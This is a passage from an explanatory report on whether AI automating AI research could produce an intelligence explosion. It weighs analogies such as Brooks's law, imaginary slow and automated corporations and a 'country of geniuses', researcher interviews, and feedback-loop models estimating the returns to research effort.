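OpenAI's figures have also improved more slowly than this calculation suggests. Between March and October, the failure rate on two-to-four-hour tasks fell from 77% to 54%, a reduction of 30%. Tadepalli's estimate implies a 77% reduction in human-only work over the same seven months. The two figures measure different things, and researchers may have given harder tasks to better agents, but the gap is a reason not to infer the share of research that is automated directly from time horizons.

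Automation can also create work for people. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If AI systems propose thousands of changes to a training method, somebody has to check which ones are real improvements. Until AI can do this reliably, checking could take up much of the time that automation saves elsewhere.

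A company could get good evidence that human work is ceasing to limit the speed of research by tracking a fixed list of research tasks, including those AI does worst, and the staff time each one takes. Success rates would have to rise quickly on the worst tasks, not just on average, and people would have to spend fewer hours explaining tasks and checking and repairing the results. The company could also give agents whole projects, chosen at random to avoid favouring easy ones, and count how many improve its main model without anyone intervening.

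## Comparisons with companies and laboratories

People on both sides of the debate argue from real organisations, such as software teams, or imaginary ones, because nobody has run an AI company with a thousand times its present research staff. Some of these comparisons involve more researchers, while others involve faster or better ones.

### Brooks's law

In the 1960s Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, which more than 1,000 people worked on at its peak. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he stated Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Sceptics apply the same reasoning to a company that suddenly has a million AI researchers.

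Brooks gives the example of a project that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it in. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work that month. The remaining seven person-months take five people at least 1.4 months, so the project takes at least 4.4 months in total, compared with five if the original three had continued alone. Brooks expects that dividing the work again and testing more pieces together would use up even that small time saving.

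If the two new people in this example had needed no training, the team could have finished after 3.8 months, ahead of the deadline. New copies of an AI agent need little training, so this part of Brooks's argument mostly doesn't apply to them.

The other part is communication. If everyone on a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the team has n(n−1)/2 communication channels. Ten people have 45 channels and 1,000 people have 499,500, so a team 100 times as large has 11,100 times as many. A million agents would have about 500 billion.

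Organisations reduce the number of communication channels by restricting who talks to whom. If 1,000 people work in teams of ten, the 100 team leaders meet in groups of ten, and the heads of those ten groups meet each other, there are 4,995 channels, 1% of the 499,500 there would be if everyone talked to everyone. But most people then learn about most of the work second-hand, which causes mistakes when parts of the work depend on each other.

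AI agents have this problem too. They coordinated well on the Fermat proof, but much less well when building a game. So the communication part of Brooks's law carries over to work that is hard to divide. But the law is about adding people to one late project, and an AI company can also put extra researchers on new projects. Brooks's more general rule is that the number of independent subtasks sets the maximum number of people, which is close to Trammell's ceiling on parallel work.

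### Small teams and the cost of hiring

Small groups have made some of the biggest advances in AI. The paper that introduced the Transformer had eight authors. In a 2025 podcast debate, Patel said that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute but a more coherent vision. If a few good researchers matter more than a large number of them, a huge AI workforce might add little.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu's partner in the debate with Patel, replied that these cases only show that poor research can hold a company back, just as a shortage of chips can. Besiroglu added that new algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips, not from universities. There is also a selection effect, because people forget the many small teams that failed. If one small team in a hundred makes a major discovery, a company that can run 10,000 such teams has a large advantage, provided they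 don't all try the same thing.

The importance of a few people can even be an argument for large gains. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei notes that a tiny number of researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, often several each. He infers that skill matters more than luck, and thinks that having many more talented, creative researchers could increase the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold. The success of small teams is therefore a reason to doubt the value of hiring thousands of average researchers, but not the value of running thousands of copies of an excellent one.

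Sceptics also ask why AI companies don't hire ten times as many people if more researchers would help so much. One answer is cost. If salaries make up a third of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill guess, hiring ten times as many people at the same pay would quadruple total spending. With a parallelisation exponent λ of 0.5, the pace of progress would rise only 3.2-fold. A company might well prefer to spend the money on chips, even though tripling the pace would be a very large gain.

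Later recruits would probably also be less able, and would need training. Current staffing therefore shows that another human researcher isn't worth much more than the cost of hiring one, but not what a company could do with researchers who cost a small fraction as much. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an AI system's attempt at a research task cost about 3% as much as an expert's.

### The reversal test

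To judge the effect of adding labour, Chan and colleagues imagine having far fewer or slower researchers. This reversal test is a good argument against the view that progress depends on chips alone.

However, losing researchers can hurt much more than gaining them helps. Suppose the pace of progress follows a curve that flattens as it approaches an upper limit m:

pace = mL / (m − 1 + L)

L is the number of researchers as a multiple of today's, and the pace is 1 at today's level. The table compares three such curves with a power law, which has no limit:

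| Upper limit on the pace | Slowdown with a tenth as many researchers | Speed-up with ten times as many | Speed-up with 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.5× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 10× | 9.1× | 5.3× | 9.9× |
| 100× | 9.9× | 9.2× | 91× |
| None (λ = 0.5) | 3.2× | 3.2× | 32× |

On all three flattening curves, losing nine-tenths of the researchers would slow research severely, but a thousandfold increase could speed it up by anywhere from 2 to 91 times. The last row has the mildest slowdown, and there a growing workforce could raise the pace without limit. So even if everyone agreed that AI research would slow to a crawl with a tenth of the staff, they could infer very little about the effect of having a thousand times as many.

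A reversal test with chips may be more useful. Taking away most of a company's chips would leave it with many researchers per chip, as full automation would. Patel mentions a survey in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked AI researchers how much they would get done with a thirtieth of their compute. They said about a third as much as usual.

In the constant-elasticity formula for compute and researchers, multiplying both inputs by 30 also multiplies the pace of research by 30. So if all the researchers with a thirtieth of the compute work at a third of the usual pace, 30 times as many researchers with all of the compute would work at 10 times the usual pace, which is a large gain but well short of proportional to the increase in researchers.

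But this calculation ignores crowding among researchers, and the survey answer may be too optimistic. Erdil objected that one person with less compute would still benefit from discoveries others made with more, but no one would have that benefit if the whole industry lost its chips. If the pace would really fall to a tenth, the same calculation gives only a 3-fold speed-up. Besiroglu said that some AI companies have several teams training models with different numbers of people and amounts of compute, but haven't published the results. These teams probably don't differ enough to show what a thousandfold change would do.

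### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, develops the reversal test into a comparison of three companies. All of them have the same total amount of computation, but very different amounts of human or AI thought:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
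| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. A chip seems 50 times slower to them, so the table gives them a fiftieth as many chips as NormalCorp for 50 times as long.

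Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about five weeks to match everything SlowCorp achieves, which would make NormalCorp at least ten times as productive over its year. They argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring at least a similar gain, with a best guess of 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be much less productive than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly faster, has to explain why the two gains would differ so much.

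Even the guessed 20-fold speedup is far less than proportional, because AutomatedCorp does 2,500 times as much thinking as NormalCorp and has better researchers. The guess covers only progress in algorithms, and AI progress as a whole also depends on new chips. Greenblatt and Lifland say that if algorithms advanced more than 20 times as fast, it would be hard to avoid at least three years' worth of overall progress in the first year.

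They try to account for crowding by making the two steps unequal. SlowCorp has a fifth as many people as NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. The comparison is fair if λ is 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both a little over 3. Most of the increase in AutomatedCorp's effective labour then comes from speed, not from the number of researchers.

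They also consider the objection that labour and compute are like land and water on a wheat farm. With a hundredth of the water, the farm would grow much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water wouldn't help much. They doubt that labour and compute are so finely balanced in AI research, because the field has kept progressing while compute has grown enormously.

One commenter on the essay replied that researchers had time to adapt to that growth, whereas SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per person and no established way to use them. A company that had always had so many chips and so little labour would already have automated much of its testing, and would lose less than the comparison suggests. Another commenter proposed spreading SlowCorp's few working hours over a much longer period, so that long training runs could finish between them, and expected SlowCorp to achieve a lot more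 that way.

Greenblatt and Lifland answer the general worry about asymmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do but have similar chips. To them, our companies would look like AutomatedCorp. If we have no reason to think human speed is special, we should expect similar gains from the next step. This is a good argument against assuming that returns run out at exactly our speed, but it doesn't show that they haven't started to run out. Unlike the aliens, we can also see which parts of our own research are held up by a lack of chips. The comparison is most useful for finding inconsistent beliefs, and the figure of 20 is still a guess.

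### A firm made of copies

The comparison with existing companies may understate what AI could do, because human organisations can't copy their employees. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Patel argues that firms today are short of talented people and of ways to train them. A company with an AI system as good as Jeff Dean, a celebrated Google engineer, could run a million copies of it. It could also copy a whole team whose members work well together.

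Patel expects copying to change management as well. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't read every proposed change to the company's code, but copies of an AI chief executive could. They could also report everything they learned to a central model, which would merge it and send out improved copies. In Brooks's terms, copying would remove the effort of training, and merging would reduce the effort of communication.

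The evidence that AI models can be copied at scale is much stronger than the evidence that the copies can pool what they learn. Companies already run many copies of the same model, but combining what thousands of them have learned into one set of lasting skills is harder. Copying also doesn't increase the supply of chips for experiments or remove the blind spots that copies share.

A company run on a single vision would also repeat that vision's mistakes everywhere. Patel accepts that a firm's internal planning needs an outside check, which for most companies comes from profits and losses. In AI research, experiments provide much of that check, so copying managers wouldn't remove the need to wait for results. Patel gives the essay's overall picture only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

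### A country of geniuses

Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is probably the best-known comparison of this kind. *Machines of Loving Grace* uses it to describe millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies can work separately or together. Amodei repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and Fortune reported in January 2026 that he thought such systems might arrive within one to two years.

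In the same essay, Amodei rejects the idea of an immediate explosion, though people often use the phrase as if it implied one. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei thinks other factors can limit the gains from intelligence in the same way. These include data, the speed of the physical world, and laws and habits that are slow to change. In a footnote, Amodei expects AI to build better AI, but thinks the effect "will be smaller than you might imagine" because the marginal returns to intelligence decrease.

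This caveat is mainly about what very capable AI could do for the rest of science. Amodei says in the same footnote that AI will continue to get smarter quickly. AI research happens mostly on computers, so it avoids many of the obstacles on the list, such as clinical trials and waiting for cells to grow, but it still needs experiments that build on each other.

EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from an economic policy institute, also questions the comparison. The share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. EIG cites research by Teresa Fort and colleagues that disputes one explanation, that ideas have become harder to find. They found that firms still get as many ideas for their research money as before and still turn them into growth. Fort and colleagues attribute the weak growth to wider trends that hold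 back all firms, and EIG suggests the slow spread of ideas between firms may be one of them.

Slow adoption of new discoveries would be a serious obstacle to faster economic growth but a much smaller one to faster AI research, because an AI company can use its own discovery in its next model without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

### What five AI researchers expected

Another approach is to ask people inside AI companies what they would expect. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading companies. They imagined each employee being replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would increase research labour 900-fold. In this scenario, the copies had their own chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

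The interviewers first asked how much faster a past project of at least a month would have gone. They then asked how long it would take AI to make the progress that would otherwise take 3, 10 or 30 years, although some of the researchers answered for other periods. These were the answers:

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Time for a given amount of ordinary AI progress | Implied speed-up |
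|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4–5; 30 in 10 | 1.5× to 3× |
| 2 | 2× to 10× | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3× |
| 3 | 8× to 11×, possibly much more | 60 years in 3 | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3–4 | 10×, falling to about 3× |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1–2 | 3×, rising to 5–10× |

Forethought summarises the researchers' estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. For 900 times as much labour, that corresponds to an exponent between about 0.1 and 0.44, so even the most optimistic researcher expected gains far less than proportional to the increase in labour. Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to shrink over time, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

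Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time it takes to run experiments, and one said that experiments were already queuing for chips. Another mentioned real-world data, which is especially scarce in robotics. One researcher raised a concern similar to Brooks's, that the copies might create work for each other by having to review each other's code.

The researchers disagreed most about how far better thinking could make up for a shortage of compute. Their estimates of the gain from experiments without bugs (which could include testing the wrong question) ranged from 5% to fivefold. Their estimates of the gain from running experiments at the smallest useful scale ranged from 5% to tenfold. Researcher 3 thought better priorities could speed up a whole project 10 to 100 times, but researcher 4 thought they hardly mattered.

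Five people are too few to represent the field, and the interviewers found them through their professional contacts. Forethought thinks their views are most typical of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before anyone had experience handing long research tasks to AI agents.

In the scenario, the copies are exactly as good as the people they replace at every task, but real systems have more uneven abilities. In another set of interviews, reported in Owen (2024), *Automation of AI R&D*, researchers thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

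The answers aren't estimates of software progress with a fixed number of chips, either. Ten years of ordinary AI progress includes ten years of growth in computing power. A company that made the same progress in one year would have only one year of that growth, so the rest of the progress would have to come from better software.

### Number, speed and quality

Some of the disagreement comes from people comparing different changes to the workforce:

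| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| Brooks's law | Number |
| Hiring ten times as many people | Number, usually with some loss of quality |
| Small teams behind major advances | Quality, with a small number |
| Reversal test | Number or speed |
| Slow corporations | Number, speed and quality |
| Firm made of copies | Number and quality |
| Country of geniuses | Number, speed and quality |
| Forethought's interviews | Number and speed |

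Someone can accept Brooks's law and still expect AI to speed up research enormously. Brooks preferred small teams of excellent programmers, and rejected them for the largest projects only because they were too slow. OS/360 took about 5,000 person-years. Brooks imagined a team of ten programmers, each seven times as productive as an ordinary one, with another sevenfold gain from having fewer people to coordinate with. They would still have needed about ten years, and the product might have been obsolete by then.

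If ten AI agents could match that team but work 50 times as fast, they would finish in about ten weeks. They would have only 45 communication channels between them, so Brooks's objection to large teams wouldn't apply. In AI research, such a team would still have to wait for its experiments, so the speedup would be less than 50-fold, but it wouldn't depend on getting a million agents to work together.

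## Whether each improvement speeds up the next

When AI systems do AI research, the better AI they produce can also do better research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion doesn't follow, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the AI systems' research ability.

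Ord describes a 1985 calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that makes Good's idea concrete. Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they think twice as fast after the first doubling and need only one year for the next, then six months, then three. Four years after the start, computers would be infinitely fast. This result depends on Solomonoff's assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In most fields, each doubling takes more work than the last.

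### The feedback equation

Chan and colleagues weigh these two effects with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the number of effective researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula without its constant:

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

The difficulty exponent β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's growth rate halves each time A doubles.

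The main evidence that β is above zero comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020), which examined research productivity, the growth that a given amount of research effort produces, in fields such as computer chips, agriculture and drug development. This productivity had fallen, so keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more researchers.

Once AI does all the research, E depends on A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes:

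growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the workforce doubles too and works 2^λ times as fast, but the next doubling of A takes 2^β times as much work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, determine which effect wins:

- If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades, although it never stops completely.
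- If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time and progress accelerates.

Falling research productivity is compatible with all three cases. Chips have become much harder to improve, but by an estimate that Forethought cites, the price of computing power still halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware, which is an r of about 7. Forethought suspects that this is somewhat too high, but r for hardware was probably still well above 1. Progress in hardware didn't become explosive because better chips did little to increase the number of chip designers. More efficient AI software would automatically increase the number of AI researchers. If software efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold in two and a half years. The number of researchers in the United States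 took about seven decades to grow that much.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. The next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks.

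The nine doublings take 17 months in total. By then software is 512 times as good as at the start and progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. If the pattern continued, A would reach infinity after about 19 months. The pattern has to break before then, and Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits.

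With λ at 0.7 and β at 1, by contrast, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The first four take 4.5, 5.5, 6.8 and 8.4 months. Nine doublings take almost nine years, and by the end progress is less than a sixth as fast as it was at the start.

Both calculations start from today's pace, as if handing all the research to AI made no immediate difference. Forethought gives an example where automation has already cut the doubling time to one month. From there, the nine accelerating doublings would take less than four months. From the same starting point, if r is 0.7 (λ = 1 and β = 1.43), each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

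### Where the estimates come from

In this model, technology grows in the long run at r times the growth rate of research effort, so:

r = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

If efficiency triples every year while research effort doubles, for example, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6.

Ho and Whitfill applied the model to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used publication data to measure research effort and compared it with estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end was just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, are consistent with both fading and rapid acceleration.

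It is hard to decide whose work to count as research effort. Chan and colleagues describe the measure of effort as the number of different authors who published in a field. But the Transformer uses residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who developed that idea, while counting everyone in computer vision adds many whose work had nothing to do with language. The error matters if the two groups grew at different rates. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than work at AI companies, so including more of it would raise the estimate of r.

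Rising compute, by contrast, has probably made estimates of r too high. The number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more or larger experiments. Methods like the Transformer also help most at large scale. With a fixed number of chips, the same researchers might have found much less.

Compute might also explain why the average estimate of λ is so high. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence that researchers duplicate each other's work. Ord notes that λ is at most 1 in the standard model. If a field's compute grew while its number of researchers doubled, and the equation has no term for compute, the estimate of λ includes the effect of the added compute.

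A lower λ wouldn't necessarily change r, because steady growth tells us more about the ratio of λ to β than about either of them. But it would delay the acceleration. All four rows of this table have the same r, about 1.39, and a first doubling of 4.5 months:

| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until the pace is ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months |
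| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 87% | 30 months |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 94% | 6 years |

So 17 months is probably too short, even if the value of r is right and nothing else slows progress. With a λ of 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, it would be two and a half years.

### Better researchers or more of them

The equation treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of the old ones. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. This is one reason to model efficiency and capability separately.

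Chan and colleagues call the assumption that ability counts in proportion "potentially questionable". The feedback loop could be stronger than the estimates suggest if a small gain in ability lets AI make discoveries that no number of weaker copies could have made, because research effort would then grow faster than A. The loop could be weaker if software improvements mostly made existing AI researchers cheaper when the company needed better ones. Existing estimates of r also use training efficiency, while the number of copies a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same for both.

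### If the researchers also need chips

Compute could matter much more than any of these measurement problems. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, so research effort could be modeled as E^(1/3) × K^(2/3), where E is the number of AI researchers and K is experiment compute. If K is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26%. Progress then accelerates only if r is above 3, rather than above 1.

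Dividing Ho and Whitfill's central estimates by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, which means progress would fade. With Chan and colleagues' own values of λ and β, each doubling would take 46% longer than the one before, instead of 24% less time.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the industry roughly tripled. With the same weights for compute and labour, these figures give an r just under 1 before correcting for fixed chips and about 0.3 after. This method avoids counting authors, but it leaves out everyone outside OpenAI whose ideas the company used.

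Dividing by three is right if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, which is disputed. If they don't, experiment compute effectively grows with A and the threshold for r goes back to 1. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, progress eventually fades whatever the value of r.

In Forethought's 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a smaller correction. They started from estimates of r in several areas of software, ranging from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Their figure for algorithms in general was about 4, because efficiency had improved by 28% a year while the programming workforce grew by about 7%. They raised their estimate for AI to between 1 and 4, partly because the data leave out post-training improvements and new abilities, each of which might double r. They then lowered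 it to between 0.5 and 2 because the supply of chips would be fixed.

Each of these adjustments is a judgement, and any one of them could move r from one side of 1 to the other. Eth and Davidson conclude only that an explosion is "at least decently likely". They also expect r to fall as software approaches its limits, but see no reason for those limits to be just above human ability. The first fully automated researchers will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

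### How strong the loop is today

All of these estimates concern what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves itself enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In simplified form, their condition is:

r × s > 1

Here s is the percentage by which research effort rises when software gets 1% better. After full automation, s is 1 if research effort (E) is proportional to the software level (A), or one-third with Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute. Today s depends on how much improvements in AI help a research workforce that is still partly human.

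Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate s using Epoch AI's capability index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research productivity, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That makes s about 0.6, and because r is about 1, the strength of the loop is also about 0.6.

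A higher estimate of algorithmic progress could easily overturn this result. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress is threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for all stages of AI development. Using the tenfold estimate would raise r to 2.1 and the strength of the loop to about 1.2, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. However, research inputs may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs were growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, and algorithmic progress were still threefold, the strength would fall to about 0.4. The 9% is also based partly on people's own reports of their productivity, which have been wrong before.

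In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part. They can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration", and they think the gain per point has been rising.

The loop could also sustain itself for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" if AI is much better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from steps that AI can improve. Making those steps ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, but making them free would cut it by only another 5 percentage points. An algorithm may also be close to its limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI research can at most double its speed.

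### Why sceptics get a weaker loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and writer Naam (2026) uses the same kind of model and concludes that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Naam expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly compared with other technologies, but argues that each step takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace.

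The feedback equation supports that last point. When β is above zero, progress slows unless research effort keeps growing, so AI could be doing a lot of research without raising the growth rate. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September 2026, which was a reasonable argument against a strong feedback loop at the time. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which weakens that argument.

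| Estimate | Situation | Strength of the loop (above 1, progress accelerates) |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Full automation, no limit from compute | 1.4 |
| Forethought | Full automation, fixed chips | 0.5 to 2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Full automation, fixed chips, compute two-thirds of spending | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Partial automation in 2026 | 0.6 |
| Naam | Data available in September 2026 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

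Some of these estimates are compatible. The loop's strength could be 0.6 while people still do much of the work, then rise above 1 when AI takes over the rest. But Chan and colleagues' calculation conflicts with Ho and Whitfill's correction. Both start from the same data and differ only in how they treat compute.

People also use "recursive self-improvement" for feedback loops of very different strengths. Cunningham and Whitfill's note lists Patel and Elon Musk among those who apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Someone who uses Lambert's definition can therefore agree that AI is helping to build its successors but deny that recursive self-improvement has begun.

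### Feedback through chips and money

The supply of chips won't stay fixed, and AI can help to increase it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model AI spreading through the economy as well as through AI research in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (July 2026). In their model, AI can speed up research on both software and hardware. They find that an explosion is possible in principle even if some tasks remain hard to automate, provided that AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

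Several weak feedback loops can also add up to a strong one. Cunningham and colleagues use this model to show that progress accelerates if the combined strength of the loops exceeds 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the extra chips and data that AI pays for added 0.5, the total would be 1.1, although neither would be enough alone. This is already partly happening at AI companies, where better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more compute.

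This is a good reason not to treat an r below 1 as proof that AI progress will slow down. But an explosion that depended on new chips would probably take much longer to develop than Chan and colleagues' 17 months.

### Why a few years of data may not settle it

Every calculation here assumes that λ and β stay roughly constant while the workforce grows enormously, but economists have mostly tested the equation on growth of a few per cent a year. The equation also leaves out Trammell's ceiling on parallel work, which could stop a larger workforce from helping.

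Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how the returns to research will change. A loop with r above 1 today could weaken later, and one with r below 1 could strengthen as AI learns to do more of the work. Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but would also look at how r has been changing and how short each round of improvement can get.

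Small errors in r matter a great deal near the threshold. If λ is 1, r is 1.05 and the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about ten years. If r is 0.95, progress slows down instead. Ho and Whitfill's narrowest 90% interval for r is more than ten times as wide as the gap between these two values.

Visible acceleration wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times its original level. Ord shows that growth like this never reaches infinity, though many models would treat it as doing so by a definite date.

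The choice of measure can also create or hide acceleration. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Each point gained multiplies a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor, so those odds have grown roughly exponentially. An AI capability index has no obviously correct scale, so a bend in its trend might partly reflect how its designers built it.

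For many purposes, it may not matter whether progress keeps accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup then stayed at ten times, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress. Ord thinks this would be enough to create many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

### The odds before 2029

In a debate that Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

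These odds depend on both when AI will be able to do the research and what will happen once it can. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, so much of the gap could come from different views on timing. Suppose two people both give a 60% chance that full automation would lead to an explosion. If one gives a one-in-three chance that full automation comes early enough and the other gives a 90% chance, their odds of an explosion before 2029 are 20% and 54%.

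Erdil and Kokotajlo also seem to disagree about compute. Erdil thinks the answers to Kokotajlo's survey overstate how much AI researchers could achieve with few chips. If Erdil is right, the correction for compute should be large, and full automation would be less likely to start an explosion even if it arrived before 2029.

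## Sudden jumps from new methods and from thresholds

AI progress can accelerate without a jump if each improvement brings the next one a little sooner. People who expect something more sudden often call it a phase change, after events such as water freezing. They use the phrase for at least four different things, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

### Four kinds of jump

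A new method can make learning far more efficient. If a company could train equally good models with a tenth of the compute, it could run many more experiments on the chips it already has. To check whether a method caused a jump, researchers can train two sets of models on the same chips and data, one with the method and one without. If it did, the models trained with it should do better on many kinds of task.

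A jump can also come when AI takes over the last task that had to wait for a person. The size of the jump depends on what limits progress next. If human work limits the speed-up to 10x and a shortage of chips would limit it to 32x, automating the last human task can make progress at most 3.2 times as fast. The change may also be gradual. If AI takes over 60% of the remaining human work at each step, the limit from human work rises from 10x to 25x and then to 62x, so chips become the main limit while people still do almost 2% of the work.

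A real jump of this kind requires AI to suddenly become able to do a task that had been hard to automate. A company could recognise one by recording how long its projects wait for people. The waiting should disappear as the pace of research rises, and the pace should fall again if the company gives that task back to a person.

Gradual automation can still be very fast. Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from doing 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

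Steady gains in ability can also produce an abrupt rise in results. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

If an AI system improved through these levels over two years, people who counted finished proofs would see almost none and then suddenly many, but they could have predicted the jump by measuring how well the system did single steps. Researchers can test for this kind of jump by looking for a smooth trend in the smaller skills that the result depends on.

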